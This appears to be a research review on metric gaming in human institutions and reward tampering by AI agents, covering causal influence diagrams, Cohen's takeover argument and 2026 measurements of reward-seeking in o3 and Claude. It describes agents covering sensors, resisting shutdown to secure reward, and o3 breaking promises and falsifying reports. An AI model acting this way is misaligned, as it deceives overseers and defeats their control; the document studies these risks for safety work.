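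Teachers in Chicago cheated more when low scores had consequences. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it later stopped promoting pupils in some grades who missed minimum scores. For a class one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, from an average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy, showed no significant change. Teachers who cheated were also less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results.

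People may game a number even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Neither Chicago policy directly affected teachers' pay, and the city closed and restaffed no elementary schools on probation during those years. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company where the money for salaries and bonuses came from sales, not from workers' individual scores on an internal measure. Workers still gamed the score to avoid reprimands and retraining, and managers told workers with low scores to ask those who gamed it most for advice.

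People are also more likely to falsify a measurement when they control the record. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Only third-grade teachers were allowed to do this, so something else about third grade might explain part of the difference Jacob and Levitt found. But the Chinese bureaus also controlled the readings that affected their officials' careers, and Gujarat's plants chose and paid the people who measured them. Volkswagen did not control the laboratory, but it could still falsify the results because it controlled the car.

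Finally, people falsify less where someone else can check. In an interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which third parties can verify, and mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. Extra work also seems to deter people. Chicago classes that combined two grades took two versions of the test, so cheating required two sets of answers, and it was 65% less likely in those classes.

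Apart from the Gujarat experiment, this evidence comes from comparing people in different circumstances, who may also differ in other ways. But the findings agree across very different settings. The attendance photographs remained reliable despite high stakes, while readings controlled by the people being judged were unreliable in both China and Gujarat.

### Designing better metrics

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) collects practical advice for people who design measures. It recommends "pre-gaming": before adopting a measure, designers imagine how people might exploit it. Designers can also keep the measure secret, choose it after the work is done, randomize the weights of its parts, combine several measures, or add human judgment. They can reward people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest possible number, and in some cases they should not measure at all.

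Most of these have drawbacks. People may see secret, random or retrospective measures as unfair, and secret measures tend to become known as people work out what earns a reward. A measure chosen afterwards also gives people feedback too late to be of much use.

Manheim argues from examples and does not test whether the advice works, but some of the evidence from Chicago and Gujarat is relevant. Manheim warns that combining several measures helps little if one kind of cheating defeats them all, and the Chicago data support this. A class that had cheated on three of the four tests was about 50 times as likely to cheat on the fourth as a class that had cheated on none of the other three.

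Asking people to meet a fixed standard instead of maximizing a measure removes the temptation to cheat for those comfortably above the standard, such as teachers of Chicago's stronger classes. But it concentrates the temptation on those just short of it. Gujarat's auditors put many of their false readings just within the limit. Jacob and Levitt single out such bright-line rules as especially likely to encourage cheating, and Manheim accepts that a fixed standard will not necessarily remove the pressure to cheat.

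Some evidence indirectly supports secrecy. Jacob and Levitt's method worked on adults who did not know that anyone would look for blocks of identical answers. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a more careful cheat, who scattered six corrections per pupil across half of a class, the method caught only 34% of cases. In Gujarat, auditors could not know which of their readings someone would repeat. But several other changes were made at the same time, and random checks are not the same as the random weights that Manheim proposes.

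An earlier version of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that organizations can often use a measure only as feedback, for example to find out who is struggling and who could mentor them. This would remove much of the reason to cheat. Before 1996, Chicago used its test mainly this way, to tell teachers and parents how children were progressing, and cheating in low-achieving classrooms rose sharply once the scores had consequences. But an organization that never rewards a measure gives up what the reward might achieve. In Rajasthan, for example, paying teachers for attendance halved their absence.

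## When does an agent gain by tampering with its reward inputs?

The teachers, auditors and officials who falsified their numbers stood to gain from better numbers and could change them. An AI agent that learns from reward can be in the same position. A *causal influence diagram* helps designers check for this before they build the agent. It is a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent maximizes.

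### Reading the diagram

A square *decision node* represents a choice the agent makes. A diamond *utility node* represents a quantity such as a reward, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these quantities. Every other variable is a round *chance node*. Solid arrows have their usual causal meaning, but dotted arrows into a decision are *information links*, which show what the agent knows when it decides. Its policy can use only that information.

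Suppose the vault's AI system earns a point whenever the camera shows a diamond. One chain of arrows runs from the system's decision to the diamond, then the picture, then the reward. Another runs from the decision to the lens, then the picture, then the reward. The burglars' skill also affects the diamond, but no arrow leads from the decision to that skill.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. So influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node. The lens lies on such a path. The burglars' skill does not, because the agent can't affect it, and neither does the noise of the vault's motors, because it doesn't affect the reward.

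Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, state this rule as a theorem. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose action d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

On the left, the choice of d affects the utility only through X. So the definition is met when the choice would still matter if it could change only X.

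Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change those. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier version of this work, doesn't count an incentive to control variables the agent can't change, because such an incentive should predict what the agent does. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The system would then no longer gain reward by changing the user's opinions, although its posts might still change them as a side effect.

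A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X. If a path exists, the theorem guarantees that some set of equations with the same arrows would create the incentive, but the real equations may not. For example, an agent gains nothing by tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

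### Two ways to raise the reward

Everitt and colleagues' model of reward tampering separates the state of the world from the way a sensor records it. The observation at time t is

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t).

S_t covers the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. Θ^O_t describes how the observation depends on those features at that moment, including where the camera points and whether anything covers the lens. The reward function sees only observations, so an agent's first action, A_1, can raise the next reward, R_2, along two paths:

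A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2

The designer wants the agent to use the upper path by moving real diamonds. The lower path also connects a decision to a reward, so the diagram doesn't rule out tampering as an instrumental goal.

Everitt and colleagues count a change in Θ^O as tampering only if it pushes Θ^O outside the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but its designer expects that, so it isn't tampering. They define the relationship loosely, by what would happen to the reward function's input if someone changed a feature that matters for the task. With a photograph over the lens, moving the diamond would no longer change the picture. Tampering can add false information or only remove information, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies a small example of each, a falsified report and a hidden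 observation.

In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function's parameters instead of its inputs. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can switch the number of points for each rock and each diamond between −1 and +1. The designer wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An optimal standard agent sets both to +1 and collects everything, even though the reward function receives accurate information throughout.

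### Pictures of diamonds on the lens

In the version of the grid with input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. The reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the latest view of the goal area. One tile elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fake objects to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent walks. Trying to add a fifth removes all of them.

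The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with pictures of diamonds and then going to the goal area. It has to go there because the reward function counts only diamonds that appear to be in that area. The grid contains one real diamond, so without tampering the agent can bring at most one to the goal area, whereas the pictures can make it look as if several are there.

Whether the agent gains by tampering also depends on how long it has. Honest work in this grid takes two steps, one up and one to the right. Suppose the agent then earns one point per step. Suppose also that tampering, by collecting the pictures and reaching the goal area, takes ten steps but then earns two points per step. In an episode of m steps, the honest agent earns m − 2 points and the tampering agent earns 2(m − 10), so tampering earns more if the episode lasts longer than 18 steps.

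Africa and Ting prove a general result for the case in which tampering needs no preparation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts a reward k steps ahead by a factor γ^k, with γ below 1. Suppose that a tampering action is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1, while no ordinary action produces more than r on average, with r below 1. Tampering for ever is worth

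1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the most any policy could earn. Taking one ordinary action and then tampering for ever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so even a single honest step loses reward, however patient the agent is. The proof doesn't apply if honest work can earn the full reward or if tampering is sometimes unavailable.

Their experiment on self-grading language models only partly supports this. On summarization, the grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when the model graded itself but the reward ignored the grade, so more than half of the gap was probably ordinary overconfidence. On sentiment classification, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and almost zero when they did not. Mistral-7B, one of the models, still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating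 its grades, so a model can tamper and do the task at the same time.

### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that controls its own inputs predates these diagrams. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box* between an agent and the rest of its environment. The box runs each observation from the environment through a program that the agent chooses, and the agent receives the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

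They considered idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which start out not knowing whether a box exists. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has one but does not use it. Trying to use the box is worth more than P, because a real box can produce a reward of 1. Not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that an agent without a box always earns 1. The first value is larger once

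P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may need to be 91% sure. Raising the expected reward from honest work can therefore delay tampering, but prevents it only if honest work already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that do not maximize reward. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would use the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal, if that took fewer steps than achieving the goal without the box. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would make the box produce something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns little from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, and the agents are too idealized to build.

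### Sharing a sensor with the reward function

Tampering may also leave an agent with less information. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and the reward function use the same camera, so the pictures on the lens also hide the real rocks and diamonds from the agent. The diagram shows this as a path from the observation O_t to the agent's next action A_t and on to a later reward. An agent that still needs to navigate therefore has some reason to keep the lens clear.

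This reason not to tamper disappears if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can cover that camera and still see. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors make the overall incentive to tamper stronger. But a separate camera may also be harder for the agent to reach, so a designer has to weigh both effects.

Even a shared sensor protects the reward only while the agent needs accurate information. An agent that has memorized the route to the goal area loses little by covering the lens. Sharing also fails if the agent can edit the part of the data that affects its reward and leave the rest alone. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizing agent receives its reward as a separate number within each observation, so it can set that number to 1 and keep everything else accurate. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they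 lose accurate information about the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program. They argue that, in a simple case, the optimal reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its program. With the box set to the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if something alters its program. So it has a good reason to observe its surroundings accurately, but no reason to do the task its designer intended.

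### When rewards may be corrupt

An agent may also encounter a false reward without doing anything to the sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They model this as a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions and rewards. This version adds a corruption function C for each state s:

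observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. In states where the sensor works, it changes nothing.

They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment. Their first theorem is an impossibility result showing that if the true reward and the corruption can be any functions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

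The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward is 1 − r wherever it is r in the first. The two corruption functions differ so that the observed rewards are identical. An agent can't tell the environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but without further information it could equally suspect the reward for baking cakes.

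Some limit on the corruption is therefore necessary. The paper assumes that the designers can guarantee that certain states, such as being back in the laboratory, are safe, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Even with these limits, and even if the agent can reach every state and stay there and high true rewards are plentiful, some sets of possible environments lead to almost the largest possible regret.

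An agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in a state where that reward is false, and so may an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent would have no incentive to deceive itself, but it can't check which states give false rewards, so it may mistake a false reward for a true one.

Everitt and colleagues found two ways to do better. One is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states, since at most q of those observations are wrong and the majority is therefore right.

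The other way is *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. This helps if corrupt states are rare and good states are common. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is no more than about 0.06 per step, under the same assumptions about an easy environment. Choosing at random helps because corrupt states are likely to be the ones a maximizing agent would choose.

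They tested this in a small grid. Goal tiles were worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward 0.01. The best quantilising agent had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one goal tile, the best true reward fell to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs, since an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there.

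This model fixes the corruption in each state in advance, so it leaves out the most important feature of the delusion box, the agent's ability to create new corruption. Everitt and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2017. The later diagrams address it with an arrow from the agent's actions to Θ^O.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A reward function could depend on everything the agent has seen and done, instead of only the latest observation. In the grid, such a *history-based* reward function could reward the agent only if it took one step up, then one step right, and then stopped. If the agent fetched a picture for the lens, it would get no further reward, however many diamonds the camera showed afterwards.

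Everitt and colleagues use this idea to prove that a reward function without the input-tampering problem exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the reward function can compare each of the agent's actions with the one the policy would have taken, and give reward only while the two match.

The proof is of little practical use because the designer would already need to know a policy that does the task, and it would be easier to program the agent to follow that policy. People use reinforcement learning so that the agent can find good policies that nobody has written down. This requires a reward function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which is difficult to design if the agent can influence the evidence of success. Another proposal is to base rewards on the agent's own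 beliefs about the world, but this has its own problems.

A history-based reward function doesn't prevent reward-function tampering either, since it can't withhold payments once the agent has replaced it.

### Newer work on agents' incentives

Since 2024, researchers have applied these ideas to other kinds of agents. *MONA* (2025) compares an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a short-sighted one that optimizes each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The ordinary agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while the short-sighted agent may have an incentive to control only the state and rewards of the current step. The short-sighted agent would have no reason to fetch a picture now to collect reward ten steps later, unless the overseer approved of fetching it. But it could still gain from tampering that raises its immediate reward.

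An agent that aims to help may still have a reason to interfere with observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI assistant and a person who each see only part of the situation. The assistant may interfere with what the person sees to communicate something that only the assistant knows. If the person chooses only by immediate reward, the assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers, but this reason disappears if the person has a channel to communicate their preferences. Interference also destroys useful information, so the assistant faces a trade-off. Its incentive to interfere is stronger when it has more knowledge that the person lacks.

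*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adds to the diagram the limits on what the developers can observe. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no direct measurement of it. They therefore can't draw an arrow from sunshine to the reward, however much they care about sunshine.

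Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback based only on a system's behaviour can't guarantee that the system learns to report what it believes, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Training may produce either an honest system or one that predicts which answers the developers would judge to be true. The two give the same answers as long as the developers judge correctly, but may differ when the developers are wrong.

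### What the analysis assumes

All these conclusions require the designer to know the causal graph. Designers choose much of it when they build the agent and its reward, but they may overlook an arrow. If nobody realizes that a robot can reach its own lens, the diagram will wrongly rule out tampering with the lens. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to systems whose causal relationships keep changing.

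The model of input tampering assumes *online* learning, in which the agent acts and learns in the same environment that produces its rewards. Many systems instead collect data first and learn from it later. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to that setting in some form, but leave the details to future work.

The analysis also assumes an agent that maximizes reward and is capable enough to find the available ways to do so. An instrumental control incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, and a trained system's policy may not be optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from an *intention*, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. For example, a system might block its camera by accident and earn more reward as a result.

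Training can produce a harmful influence even when the training set-up contains no incentive for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that researchers have usually judged incentives by whether the agent could, during training, raise its reward by changing the reward function. By that standard, some influence on people's preferences counts only as an accidental side effect of optimization. The paper instead judges incentives by how the environment actually works, so an agent can have an incentive for influence that the training set-up does not represent.

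## Would a learning agent conclude that the reward signal is the goal?

Causal influence diagrams show when an agent that maximizes reward would gain by tampering. But a learning agent has to work out from experience where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent may conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, since no observation can refute this.

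### The box and the camera

Their example avoids the difficulty of writing a good reward function by supposing that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation, and some hypotheses are closer still, such as that reward equals the number travelling down the wire. All of these hypotheses fit the past equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

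The distal and proximal hypotheses lead to different plans, though. An agent that accepts the distal one will try to improve the world, while an agent that accepts the proximal one can get full reward by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens.

### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Michael Cohen explained in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

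| No. | Assumption | A case in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where reward comes from. | A narrow task that needs no such reasoning |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks information that is worth its cost. | An agent designed to avoid anything unfamiliar |
| 3 | It does not start with a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. | A program that only ever plays chess |
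| 4 | It can test the two hypotheses cheaply. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably find some way to take control of its reward. | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6 | It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. | An agent no more capable than the people opposing it |

Assumptions 1 and 3 produce the ambiguity, because the agent thinks of both hypotheses and takes both seriously. Assumptions 2 and 4 then lead it to run a test. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 points per step from honest work and would earn 1 if it controlled the camera. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p and has m steps left, a test is worth up to about 0.4pm points. With p at 1% and a million steps left, that is 4,000 points, so the agent should run the test even if it loses one point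 by doing so. With only five steps left, the test is worth at most about 0.02 points, and the agent should not run it. It also should not run the test if it has a million steps left but p is one in a billion.

### What a sheet of paper reveals

To test the hypotheses, the agent has to show the camera a different number from the one on the box. Say the box displays 0.4 and the agent holds up a sheet of paper with a "1" on it. To allow for glitches, let each hypothesis assign probability 0.999 to the reward it predicts and 0.001 to the other number.

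Before the test, each past reward had the same probability under both hypotheses, so an agent that began with 1% on the proximal hypothesis still has 1% on it after a million rewards. Now it receives a reward of 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(proximal | reward = 1) = (0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

A second test with the same result raises this to 99.99%. The agent has not made a mistake, since its reward does come through the camera. It could also draw the same conclusion without deliberately running a test, for example if a leaf blew across the lens and changed the reward.

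Designers might stage such tests themselves before the agent does, and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis would still fit with a small amendment: reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody is pressing the button. Many such amendments might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would dismiss it from the start, and Cohen would like people to investigate whether this could work.

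### Securing the camera

An agent that now accepts the proximal hypothesis will want to control what the camera sees, and under assumption 5 it can probably find a way. The plan with the highest long-term reward also prevents people from switching the agent off, as they would if they noticed it had covered the lens for an afternoon. Assumption 6 applies to this part of the plan.

Cohen and Hutter add in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that the agent would never finish securing its reward. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, making a permanent reward of 1 slightly more certain. People need some of that energy to grow food, so they would not survive if the agent won the competition for it.

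Using other advanced agents as guards may not help. Cohen expects that they would also want control of their rewards. The most capable agent could then offer to secure all the agents' rewards in return for being left alone, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

The first four assumptions are enough to make an agent care about the camera's number instead of the box's, and it can then tamper wherever it can reach the camera. Only the prediction of a catastrophe needs all six. Cohen doubts that a less capable agent would tamper, because it would expect people to shut it down, but this assumes that someone is watching and that the agent looks far ahead. Metoyer's grid-world agents, which reset their own needs, had no such reason to avoid tampering.

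### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen and colleagues discuss five kinds of agent that might avoid this outcome, along with their main worries about each.

A *myopic* agent cares only about rewards in the near future, so a test would use up too much of the time it cares about. An agent that collects reward until a timer runs out might break the timer, so how far ahead it can safely look depends on how long breaking the timer would take, not on how long seizing power would take. Cohen's version also seals the agent and its operator in a room until the session ends, and everyone else benefits only from what the operator has understood. The agent then has no reason to influence anything that happens after the operator leaves, but it might still manipulate the operator to get better ratings.

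An agent trained by imitation predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator shouldn't try to. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that ideally everyone would stick to this method. But it limits the agent to roughly human performance, and developers want agents that perform better than people.

Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues used to avoid corrupt rewards, can also start from an imitation of a person. The agent then acts as the person would in, for example, the best 10% of cases. But an uncertain imitator may give a bizarre plan a one-in-a-million chance because it can't rule the plan out. An agent that draws from the best trillionth of cases could then pick that plan every time, and so behave like an ordinary maximizer. Cohen has worked on an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident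 a person would take, and otherwise requests another demonstration.

A *risk-averse* agent considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. Such an agent rates covering the camera poorly because that plan earns no reward in at least one model. When every plan looks bad, the agent lets a human mentor act, and in theory it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. It is less clear how far the agent could surpass the mentor, and Cohen was having trouble making the idea work in practice at the time of the interview.

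In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent receives no reward and infers people's goals from their actions. A similar ambiguity arises because the agent learns about those actions from a recording. It might conclude that their purpose was to put human-like actions on the record, a goal it could satisfy by taking over the recording machine. Cohen concedes that an agent is perhaps more likely to dismiss this hypothesis as far-fetched.

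### Could the agent assume the right answer?

An agent with a strong enough prior for the distal hypothesis would never test it. Cohen accepts this for a program that has only played chess. For such a program, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler idea than a theory about planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the winner. Even if the program suspected the second theory, it could hardly test it by making chess moves.

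Cohen answers that an agent doing useful work in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed this hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable ones too and perform worse. This argument is plausible for an idealized reasoner that weighs explicit hypotheses by their simplicity. It is weaker for a neural network, whose biases come from its architecture and training data. Nobody has derived from these how strongly such a network would favour one hypothesis over the other.

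### Does training create a wish for reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, rejects the idea that a learning agent looks for the source of its reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner considers a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network to make the decisions that led to the press more likely in similar situations. This strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing rubbish, picking it up and putting it in the bin, but it need not make the robot want someone to press the button.

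If the robot cares about clearing rubbish by the time it finds out what the button does, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. Turner similarly argues that knowing cocaine would be very rewarding doesn't make people cross the world to try it.

Turner disputes the common reply that training must eventually produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution, Turner argues, selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours "seek red objects" just as much as "seek reward".

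Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accepts that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis, because it is a simple goal that leads an agent directly to behaviour that training reinforces. But the same reasoning makes several similar goals plausible. It does not support every goal that involves a number called "reward". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that raises the reward stored in its log files without changing the reward that training uses. Training gives this agent no advantage, so there is no reason to expect training to produce that goal.

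Cohen's main counterexample is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early scores to work out what counts as success in each game and then pursue that. The agent is treating an observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with the observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and learns only from what has happened. Evolution has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could try out such situations in advance.

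The two sides are partly describing different agents. Turner's essay is about *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building an explicit world model. Turner grants that AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, would maximize reward. Cohen's argument is about agents that keep learning from reward while they act. A model-free method could still train a network to do this, since that ability would earn reward in the video games. So we can't tell which description fits an agent just from its training method.

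Turner has since given up the essay's argument that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward because an agent early in training knows nothing about it. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later TurnTrout essay, Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make it a system's main aim.

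### Would the agent run the test?

Cohen's argument also depends on the agent considering the test worthwhile. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, explains why the reward function may not determine whether it does. In many designs, an agent judges a plan by a learned *value function*, which uses past rewards to estimate how good the plan is. The reward function gives a reward only after the agent has acted.

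The two can disagree about plans unlike anything in the agent's past. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some even take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward function to match what they already value. An agent like this might recognize the sheet of paper as a way to get more reward and still leave it alone.

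The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the agent treats reward. Cohen's agent is unsure of its goal and treats reward as evidence about it, so a test is useful. The agents that Turner and Byrnes describe already have goals and treat reward as something that could change them.

Byrnes does not find this reassuring. Further training fits the value function ever more closely to the reward function, including its errors, which can lead the agent to tamper with the reward. With less training, the agent keeps whatever values it formed first, which may not be the ones its designers wanted. Byrnes considers stopping the updates at a fixed time too crude a solution. An agent that edits its own reward function to protect its values is tampering with it, even if the agent never wanted the reward.

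### Mistaking people's means for their ends

Agents that learn from people's choices face a similar ambiguity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but she would welcome a healthier ice cream only if she eats vegetables for her health.

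An example with three states shows how much damage the wrong reading can do. An agent waits in the first state, where it earns nothing and has a small chance at each step of moving to the second. The second state is an unpleasant preparation in which the agent loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the third state, where it gains M points before returning to the first.

Let M be 100 and the chance of leaving the first state 1%. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent has learned a reward function that gives the preparation 5 points instead of −1, because people value it as a way to reach the payoff. A cycle then earns about 1.03 points per step under the learned function, but staying in the preparation state forever earns 5 per step. The agent stays there, and the person loses a point at every step, which is the worst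 possible outcome.

A standard method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error. It assumes that people compare short sequences of events only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from suitable one-step comparisons, the reward learned for a state equals that state's long-run value plus a constant. They prove severe harm only for the three-state example, but they expect the problem in other settings where large payoffs are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

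No sensor is at fault in Alice's case, and an experiment could help. An assistant that offered her a healthy ice cream would learn something about what she really wants. The experiment in the box-and-camera example leads the agent away from what people want, because it shows only how the reward reaches the agent.

### Do trained models represent or pursue reward?

Language models contain information about reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of neurons that encode how well things are likely to go, and others that encode the difference between expected and actual reward. The paper uses the first set to estimate the model's confidence in its answers. A model can encode how well things are likely to go without having high reward as its goal.

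Evidence that models act on their beliefs about reward is more recent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these roles reversed. The difference between the two copies' behavior shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

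Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more often on harmless questions of coding style, while their choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

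Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a particular party and then trying to identify that party. This mostly worked, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The increase during o3's training was also much clearer on some coding tests than on others.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and colleagues, also reviews findings from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Researchers also weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The paper describes these findings as evidence of awareness, not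 as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

These results count against the idea that training leaves models indifferent to what earns reward. They do not show that a model wants reward for its own sake, because o3 may have been trying to satisfy the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner has published a stricter test for a true reward-seeker. After ordinary training, a system that can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner notes that in one Anthropic experiment designed to encourage such tampering, Claude changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The late version of o3 put what it believed the grader rewarded ahead of what its developers wanted, but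 it did not interfere with the grader.

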